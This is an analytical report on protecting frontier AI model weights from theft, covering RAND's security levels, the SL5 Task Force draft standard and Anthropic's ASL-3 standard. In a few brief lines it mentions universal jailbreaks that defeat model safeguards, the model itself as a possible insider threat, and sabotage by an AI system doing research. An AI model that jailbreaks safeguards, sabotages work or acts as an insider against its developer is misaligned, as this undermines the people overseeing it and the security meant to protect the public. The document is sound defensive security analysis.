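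Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for reaching it. The benchmarks include two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says it meets SL3 may mean that it could withstand an OC3 attack, or only that it has the listed measures in place. An auditor can check the second claim far more easily than the first, but a company could have all the measures and still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker.

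### What the feasibility scores mean

For every vector and every tier, RAND gives a feasibility score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
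| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score describes one operation against an average technology company whose security is at SL1. If the vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other attacks to obtain them. The score also allows for the chance that the attacker decides the attempt is too costly or risky.

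The scores are therefore not probabilities that a given laboratory will lose its weights. The score of 5 for OC4 attackers who look for additional copies means that such an operation has a better than 80 per cent chance of making progress this way at an average company. An AI laboratory may be much better protected, and the attacker may find an encrypted copy and still need the key. If a theft took three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Alternative routes and repeated attempts would raise the overall risk again. Estimating the probability for one laboratory would also require knowing how many operations it faces, which the scores do not cover.

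RAND is inconsistent about whose chances it estimates. The note to its table refers to an arbitrary actor from the tier, while the fuller explanation refers to the actor in the tier who is best at a given attack. The difference could be large in OC3, which includes both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates, since they are good at different things.

RAND also used the scores to help decide which measures went into which benchmark. It generally placed a measure against a vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. This treats an attack with a score of 1 as infeasible, although its chance of success could be almost one in five. RAND says that eight vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states (its table shows nine). The SL3 benchmark may contain no measures specifically against these vectors, so a developer that cannot accept a small chance of a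 successful attack through each of them needs to add measures that are not in the benchmark.

### Stray copies

Of the attack vectors in RAND's report, additional, less secure copies are the most relevant to a claim to control every copy. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't spent enough on protecting them. Others survive by accident, such as checkpoints and other files left over from training, or a researcher's copy that was supposed to be temporary.

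This is one of only nine vectors with the top score for OC4. RAND's evidence for it comes from thefts and losses of other kinds of data. A thief stole a laptop holding personal data on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers took user data from database backups that Uber kept in a less secure environment. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick of confidential security plans in the street. These cases show that organisations lose track of sensitive files, but not how often they lose track of model weights. A checkpoint of several terabytes is less likely than a set of documents to end up on a lost USB stick, so a forgotten backup is a more plausible risk.

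At SL1, RAND asks for access controls, logs and encryption on a best-effort basis, and doesn't limit the number of copies. At SL2, developers must keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and use strong encryption with the keys in a key management system. RAND accepts that there may be "multiple untracked copies" on the internal network, since researchers may copy the weights to another server to work with them, but the SL2 requirements apply to those copies too. The developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for them. RAND is stricter in its summary of SL2, where it calls it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

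SL2 in effect describes part of the protected set as "all copies of the weights" instead of listing the copies. If every copy met the requirements, a developer would not need to know how many there were. But a single stray copy on a badly protected server would mean that not all copies were protected, and regular searches can't rule one out. A search of the internal network misses a backup at an outside storage company. The search software also has to recognise weights that are compressed, split into shards or stored under an uninformative file name.

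Even a search that finds every stray copy leaves each one exposed until the search runs. If a developer searches once a month and researchers make stray copies at random times, a copy stays exposed for half a month on average. An OC2 operation lasts several weeks, so it could easily overlap with that period. Preventing stray copies is safer, but only if the mechanism covers every way to make one. RAND also leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

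SL3 is much stricter. A developer may keep weights only in a small number of centrally managed locations, for example one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy and agree on the number of copies in advance, and the developer records each copy.

Even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

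- They can use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. A function that returned a single weight would fail the review, because a user could call it again and again.
- They can run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data leaves it.
- They can work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network, in a room that nobody can enter or leave with a storage device.

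The isolated room is an exception to the ban, since people inside can read the weights directly but can't take them out. RAND notes that many current practices, including the use of popular software for debugging and for studying what models represent internally, satisfy none of the three conditions because they give full access. Research groups that load complete checkpoints onto their own machines would have to change how they work.

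SL3 brings a developer much closer to closure, because a small number of locations and a record of every approved copy amount to an inventory. However, its storage rule only prevents new copies. A copy a researcher made two years earlier, when the company was at SL1, may still exist. An SL3 developer must also meet the SL2 requirements, but it can do so by preventing copies instead of searching for them, so it could comply with both levels without looking for the old copy. Before relying on the SL3 rule to claim closure, a developer should search everywhere earlier copies could be, including backups.

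The storage rule is also aimed at employees, but software creates disk caches and crash dumps automatically. RAND refers only to "the weights" and doesn't say whether the rule covers an early checkpoint, a rejected merged model or an adapter. Its account of stray copies implies that leftover checkpoints matter, but a developer could read the rule as applying only to the finished model. The developer could then satisfy the wording of SL3 while leaving a nearly finished checkpoint on an ordinary server.

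### How many people should have access

The experts disagreed strongly about how many people a developer should authorise to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These limits allow up to 170 people in total if no one belongs to more than one group.

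The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance per year (a made-up rate) of trying to steal the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 2 per cent with 20 people, 16 per cent with 170 and 63 per cent with 1,000. A larger group also gives outside attackers more people to bribe or impersonate.

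The calculation wrongly treats all access as equal. RAND argues that interfaces designed to prevent copying can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. The 20 people who can make copies clearly count as holders, while someone who can only send text to the model does not. The status of the 100 people who can run their own code depends on whether output limits work, and the experts disagreed about that too.

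A developer's total of permitted holders should also include people who can change the access rules, unless the developer can show that none of them could do so alone. An engineer who maintains the interface might rewrite it to give themselves full access, even if they have no permission to read the weights. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code.

### The limits of expert judgement

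The benchmarks rest mainly on expert opinion. RAND did not test them by building a system that met one and hiring people to attack it. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' views but doesn't give their range, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 3 means that everyone chose 3 or that opinions ran from 1 to 5.

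RAND checked experts' opinions against known attacks and disregarded claims that the evidence directly contradicted. For example, it would disregard an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a tier if attackers in that tier had carried it out several times. This check can show that a score is too low but not that it is too high, because attackers may be capable of attacks that aren't publicly known. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat.

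RAND's experts agreed much more about what is feasible for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5, and they largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Public evidence is also most plentiful at these lower levels. Some experts thought that the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that claims to have reached SL4 therefore needs to explain much more than one that claims SL2, because most of RAND's experts would recognise what SL2 means.

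The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It noted that language models were already automating the writing of deceptive emails tailored to their targets. Automation also affects the tiers, which RAND defines partly by the number of people involved. A group of ten that hands much of its work to AI systems might achieve what RAND expected of a larger team. Developers who use the tiers today should therefore treat the headcounts as a measure of the total work done by people and AI systems.

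The report is most reliable as a checklist of attack vectors. Most of the vectors are backed by real attacks, which is good evidence that a developer should consider each one, even if the report's scores for them are rough.

### When the thief takes the method

In its rules on copies, RAND assumes that the thief wants the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who takes the method instead. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems substantially better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. The definition excludes weights and raw data.

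The report, also from RAND, keeps the five attacker tiers and adds five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) alongside the levels for weights, which it renames WSL1 to WSL5. It lists 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights. These include coaxing information out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and risks from former employees. Besides adding these six, the report drops some of the earlier 38 vectors, including distillation, and adds others.

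In terms of closure, a stolen insight lowers m(U), the least it would cost an adversary to build an equivalent from uncontrolled material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a secret method 16 months ahead of public knowledge would reduce the computing power needed to a quarter. This estimate is rough because the trend averages many improvements, and a single one may save much more or much less.

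The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which matched leading American models of the time on several tests. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief with the finished recipe could skip many of the experiments. An OC4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, could in principle pay for a run of that size and have up to $4.4 million left for the theft, the data and the engineers. An OC3 group with $1 million could not afford the run, but might sell the recipe to someone who could.

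Stolen weights are more useful at first than a stolen method, because the thief can run them right away. The method may be more valuable in the longer term, because the thief can use it in many successive models. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them.

An inventory of files can't show who has an insight, because people share insights in conversation as well as in code, documents and chat messages. Workshop participants said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Weights are easier to defend because the files are large, whereas a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of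 authorised people, and ISL4 adds cryptographic separation between them. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and even have to live on site.

The evidence has the same weakness as in 2024, since it comes largely from the judgements of 20 experts. Half of them attended a workshop in May 2025, and the rest contributed separately. The experts agreed that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks and that compartments were essential, but they disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Most of those with an intelligence background considered these measures essential against states, while some with a conventional cybersecurity background doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost.

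Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That reasoning is incomplete for a developer that claims to control every copy. If its claim covers OC4 attackers, it must also consider what they could build with the insights it protects only at ISL2. An attacker that could use those insights to build an equivalent model for less than $10 million would not need to steal the weights.

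## The 2026 draft standard for Security Level 5

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to change that. It published version 0.1 of a standard in March 2026 and posted it as a preprint in May. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and four colleagues, 2026) still lists the version as 0.1 after an update on 4 June. The six wrote the standard with advice from a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

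The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. For now, it asks them only to prepare, so that they could switch to that level within six months of deciding to. A company that follows the draft today might be choosing a building site and negotiating with chip makers while its weights remain on ordinary servers.

Companies are still far from SL5. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a conference talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

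### A partial list of controls

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, which means it adapts the catalogue to a particular use. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve sensitive actions but lets each organisation choose which actions. The task force adds that this control should apply above all to operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff.

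Version 0.1 covers just over 40 controls, from ten of the catalogue's twenty families. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue, and RAND expects a company to be able to implement them within six to twelve months. The SL5 list is shorter because the task force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. The task force plans to build the complete standard on IL6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

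The standard has no legal force. NIST has published its own draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, with comments due by 25 September 2026. That draft is also voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts.

### The adversary and the covered models

The task force adopts RAND's top attacker tier, OC5, whose operations may involve 1,000 experts, years of work, $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Its standard therefore specifies the adversary and the effort, two of the five parameters of a claim of control. Like RAND, the task force says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

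The set of protected assets is less clearly defined. It includes "covered models", research, software, the data that goes into the models, and outputs that someone could use to distil them. A model is covered if its capabilities exceed a threshold that each organisation sets for itself, so two companies could both claim SL5 even if one protects every model it has trained in the past year and the other protects only its most capable model.

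A capability threshold also works badly for unfinished models, because a checkpoint may score below it until an attacker finishes the training. The last stages of Olmo 3's training cost an estimated 565,000 dollars. Even if finishing a checkpoint cost a hundred times as much, it would take less than 6 per cent of an OC5 attacker's billion-dollar budget. A developer that wants closure against this adversary should therefore apply the threshold to the capability a checkpoint could reach if an attacker spent a billion dollars on it, not to its present score.

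### Where the weights may be

Each main part of the design prevents a particular kind of stray copy and leaves others possible.

| Requirement | Stray copy it prevents | Copy that can still exist |
|---|---|---|
| A network with no outside connections | A backup uploaded to an outside cloud service | Copies elsewhere on the network |
| Weights only in inner enclaves | A researcher's working copy on another machine | Any number of copies inside an enclave |
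| One facility per enclave, with no direct network links between enclaves | An automatic replica at a second site | A copy that staff carry there |
| Encrypted physical media for large transfers | A readable copy on a lost drive | An encrypted copy on the drive |
| Signed code only | A copy made by an unapproved script | Copies made by approved software |
| Encryption down to the accelerator | A readable copy in the host computer's memory | Readable weights inside the accelerator |

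The outer network may connect several sites over encrypted links, but it has no connection to the internet. Every machine on it must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The draft forbids wireless devices there and requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Thiergart wrote in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, a practice these rules would end.

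The Weight Enclaves are smaller isolated networks inside this network, and only they may hold covered models. All work that needs direct access to the weights takes place there, including training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's internal workings. Because the rule covers a location rather than a list of files, any copy that software in an enclave writes automatically, such as a disk cache or crash dump, stays behind the same barrier as the original, even if nobody knows it exists.

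Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights would take too long to get out. The task force says this limit works only if covered models are much larger than the outputs staff need to send out, and that developers otherwise need different controls. An adapter or an encryption key is small enough to leave quickly, so a developer would have to protect both by other means.

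The standard also bans interactive coding inside enclaves, although RAND's SL3 benchmark allows it on an isolated network. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who wanted to study a covered model would write a program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before running it in the enclave. Researchers can experiment quickly on the outer network, but only with lower-risk models or through an interface to a covered one.

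Accelerators in the enclaves must check the signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that perform individual mathematical operations. An attacker who controls the host computer might still be able to leak the weights by arranging individually harmless operations into a particular sequence. To prevent this, the task force suggests that the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or engineers could combine many operations into one larger program and check it as a whole. The task force lists as an open question whether these methods are feasible for training, inference and research.

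A signed program can still copy the weights, because a signature shows only that someone approved the program. If reviewers approve a loading program without noticing that it saves the weights to disk, every machine that runs it will hold an extra copy. These copies will still be inside the enclave, but the developer will overlook them when deleting the model.

### Encryption down to the accelerator

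The SL5 draft assumes that an attacker may control the host computer, whereas Jain and colleagues' CloakLM, which scrambles weights in accelerator memory, treats the host as trustworthy. The draft therefore requires a strict form of confidential computing, in which the accelerator itself controls what the host can read. Before the accelerator decrypts incoming data, it must block the host's access to the memory that will hold that data. After its calculations, it must encrypt the results before the host can read them.

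During a training run, a checkpoint staged in the host's memory on its way to disk would therefore be encrypted, and a crash dump from the host would contain no readable weights. The accelerators must also encrypt the data they send one another, so that an intruder in the data centre can't collect the weights by tapping the cables between chips.

An accelerator has to prove by remote attestation that it has these protections before anyone sends it a model. When the accelerator starts, it records which firmware it is running and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Whoever holds the model then checks the signature. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that uses attestation in a similar way and releases a model's key only to approved machines. It also says that any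 such check has a weakness, because an attacker who has extracted the key from a chip can produce signatures that look exactly like the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

The weights must also be readable in the accelerator's computing cores while they process them. The task force therefore requires protection against tampering wherever data is readable, and mentions erasing the data as a possible response. It asks developers to test a sample of the accelerators they buy, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory.

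Developers cannot add most of these features later, because chip makers have to include them before a design goes to the factory. A company that wants them in 2028 therefore has to agree on them well before then. The task force does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Outside experts also see this work as important and unfinished. When Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

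### Derivatives, backups and deletion

The control specifications refer to "covered models" and never mention checkpoints, quantized copies, adapters or merged models. A quantized copy would probably reach the same capability threshold as the original, but an adapter would not reach it alone, so a developer could reasonably read the standard as either including or excluding adapters.

They do not mention backups of weights either. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a European specification that does. It requires platforms to support backups and the recovery of interrupted training, and to offer a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of a model's development and training. This could help a developer work out which checkpoints once existed. However, the backup requirement is meant to prevent data loss, and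 a developer that follows it will have more copies to control.

The draft's one relevant instruction on removable media is that transfers too large for an enclave's outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". The task force does not say who should keep a record of the drives, how many there may be, or what should happen to a drive after its contents reach the other site. Two-person approval would presumably apply to making the copy. Unless someone wipes or destroys the drive afterwards, it still holds a copy that any adversary who obtains both the drive and the key could use.

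The rules on keys are more detailed, but they concern protecting keys in use. Accelerators must keep keys in a separate secure component that the host cannot access. The specifications set no rules for backing up, replacing or destroying keys. They also have no procedure for deleting a covered model when the developer retires it, or for disposing of old drives and accelerators.

Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete, so these omissions don't mean that the task force considers such copies harmless. NIST's catalogue already has controls for backups, wiping storage media and recording where sensitive information is kept. The complete standard may include them, but NIST wrote them for information in general. Its backup control requires organisations to make copies and protect them, but would not by itself limit how many copies of a trillion-parameter model a developer can have. Until a later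 version covers this, a company could follow every instruction in the draft and still not know how many copies it has.

### Copies that serve customers

The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network. That suits training, research and the company's own use of a model. MATS, a research training programme, describes the task force's aim as SL5 for companies' "core internal operations". But most developers earn money by running their models for outsiders over the internet, and the draft makes no provision for the copies that do this. The open problems Thiergart listed in her 2025 talk included whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

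A developer could keep a covered model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one. This would be consistent with the standard but expensive, since the company could not sell its best product. If the developer instead serves the covered model from ordinary data centres, an OC5 attacker can steal a copy there without breaching the enclaves. The developer's research network could still meet SL5, but the developer would not control every copy of the model at that level.

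RAND has proposed a third option, a secure inference data centre divided into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, connect the parts. RAND says companies could build such centres now with proven technology, but the centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they would not replace the data centres behind a popular chatbot.

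Small secure centres could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes using government pilot facilities to house such models in an emergency. Moving the final weights would still leave any checkpoints and researchers' copies on ordinary storage, and the SL5 control specifications include no method for finding copies made before a model became covered. A developer could avoid the problem by treating every large training run as covered from its first day, but this would slow work on models that turn out to be harmless.

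### Training at more than one site

Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and enclaves may not have direct network links. These rules conflict with training a single model across several data centres. In the simplest form of such training, each site works on different data and sends the others an adjustment for every weight after every step. These adjustments take up as much space as the weights if both are stored at the same precision.

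A connection fast enough for this kind of training could therefore carry the entire model off the site in the time of a single step. If a developer slowed the connection so that the weights took a year to cross it, each exchange of adjustments would also take a year. Sites can compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, but a thief could also compress the weights. The task force recognises the conflict and lists distributed training among its key open questions. Unless it finds a solution, a developer must either fit each large run into one building or allow a connection the standard was designed to exclude.

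### Vetting without a government

The standard sorts staff into five Sensitivity Levels, according to their access to covered models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a private version of the disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and others who can vouch for them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort.

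A company cannot check a person's history as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can. The task force calls private vetting "inherently limited" and suggests that developers may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Nevo also thinks better screening might require changes to employment law, and cites the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent. Ordinary government clearance would be hard to use instead, because Thiergart considers it too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. The task force has not yet worked out how to screen these employees to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California.

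Two-person rules offer some protection when vetting fails, because a spy would need a partner. They are weaker against an OC5 attacker, who has years to recruit or place a second person. The standard also names the model itself as a possible insider but leaves specific measures against it to later work.

Developers might also need government help beyond vetting. According to Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official cited in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. The draft lets a company's own security officers certify that a Red Zone meets the intelligence agencies' construction rules, but the task force is unsure how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. Developers also have no completed SL5 site to learn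 from. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against top-priority state operations, and the task force is still building mock data centres to test its design.

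## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

The SL5 draft describes facilities that nobody has built yet, while Anthropic has made a public claim about security it already operates. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) consists of two standards, one against misuse by users and one against theft of the model's weights. Both come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as a conditional promise to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability.

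Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic reserved the right to turn the measures off if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, was not close to it. Whether ASL-3 is in place therefore depends on the model and the date.

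### Which attackers the standard covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company activated the standard, requires the company to show that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then lists the attackers this covers and those it excludes.

| Attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | Yes |
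| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders compromised by a state | No |
| State programmes using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | Yes |
| State programmes that "specifically target us" | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on software flaws unknown to the maker | No |

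Anthropic left out the targeted state programmes and the ten or so groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, so a model that helps beginners adds little to the state's abilities. But this argument applies only to the first thief. A state agency that stole the weights could pass them on or lose them, and the next holder might be the kind of beginner the threshold is about.

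Whether the policy covers a state programme depends on its method of attack. The policy covers an agency that sends the same deceptive email to a thousand companies, but not one that designs an attack specifically against Anthropic. A state that got past strong defences would probably have needed a targeted attack, so most successful state thefts would be out of scope.

The policy does not specify limits on the attacker's money, staff or time, and the types of attack it mentions give only a rough idea of the effort involved. ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 because they share a number. SL3 covers insiders who already have access, but Anthropic excludes them from ASL-3, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

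### The change eight days before activation

Anthropic changed its rule on insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the activation. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote and gives both the old and new exclusions.

| Insider | Until 13 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
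| Employee with such access, acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Insider compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated insider compromised by a state | Excluded | Excluded |

The new footnote defines basic and sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. An engineer with ordinary computer skills therefore counts as sophisticated if they have the right permissions. Someone who could request access but has not done so fits both definitions.

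Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat it was concerned about involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to a second threshold, for models able to automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic said the main danger at that threshold was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

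The day after the activation, critics objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, since Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. They also pointed out that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a gang that Anthropic promises to withstand could use an excluded engineer's access. And they suspected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement because its controls did not meet the original version. The public record doesn't show whether that suspicion was right, because Anthropic might have complied by temporary means that were too burdensome to keep up.

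Anthropic's reasoning has a gap because the company considers how many employees could steal a model, but the harm depends on how many people could use the stolen copy. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic fears from a jailbreak. A leak would also be harder to repair, since Anthropic can block a jailbreak but can't recall published weights. In the activation report, Anthropic says that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that is central to its threat model. The exclusion may still be defensible if such a leak is very unlikely, but Anthropic has published no estimate of the likelihood.

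### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Anthropic's weights also sit in data centres owned by other companies. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a model can be no safer than the computers that run it. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and he thought such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get access to the machines if a senior executive approved. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6 per cent, but he objected that Anthropic had promised to withstand such an attempt and probably could not.

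Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee in the same discussion cited a US government definition of insider threats to argue that people at a partner company with authorised access also count as insiders.

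Habryka estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with that authorisation, and had asked around but still did not know why the policy referred to access to *systems* instead. He thought the standard did cover partners' staff who could reach the machines without authorisation, and believed that Anthropic was protected against them, but said that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details.

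Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy covers partners' environments under a separate heading. That doesn't settle whether the protection is good enough. One commenter cited Amazon's server design, which gives Amazon's own staff no way to read customers' data and which an outside security firm had reviewed. Habryka answered that a skilled team with unlimited physical access to a machine could still extract the weights. Neither side could point to a published test on the machines that run Claude.

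### The controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and covering an attack from the first break-in to the removal of the weights. The report describes four of the controls in more detail.

Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account would still need to deceive or compromise somebody else. Everyone who uses this system can request access, so they are all sophisticated insiders. The control therefore guards against people whom Anthropic's standard doesn't promise to stop. It may well stop some of them, but a reader can't hold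 the company to that.

Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls limit outgoing traffic. Because the weights are large, the limits slow any attempt to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice the transfer and block it. The limits in the SL5 draft also rely on the size of the weights. When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult. It said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft requires.

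The third control lets only approved programs run on company devices, which blocks simpler malicious software. The fourth requires additional reviewers for some code changes and requires engineers to sign their contributions cryptographically. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which saves staff time but means that a model helps protect the systems that hold models.

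The remaining measures include locked-down offices, vetted hardware suppliers, central logs and decoys. In a non-binding plan of October 2024, Anthropic proposed using fake model weights as decoys to expose anyone who opened them. At activation, 5.2 per cent of staff worked on security and related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that the standard anticipates. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some controls had exceptions when the company declared the standard in place. It did not publish how many exceptions there were or which controls they affected.

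### Which files count

Anthropic names model weights as the asset that ASL-3 security protects. Its wider security programme protects other intellectual property and customer data. The published standard and activation report do not address most of the assets involved in a training run.

| Artifact | Position under ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Weights of a model that Anthropic has placed under the standard | Covered |
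| The same weights on a partner's machines | Covered, through equivalent controls at the partner |
| Intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state | Not mentioned |
| Quantized copies, merged models and adapters | Not mentioned |
| Backups of weights | Not mentioned |
| Models trained on Claude's outputs | Not mentioned |
| Training methods and other secrets | Outside the standard |

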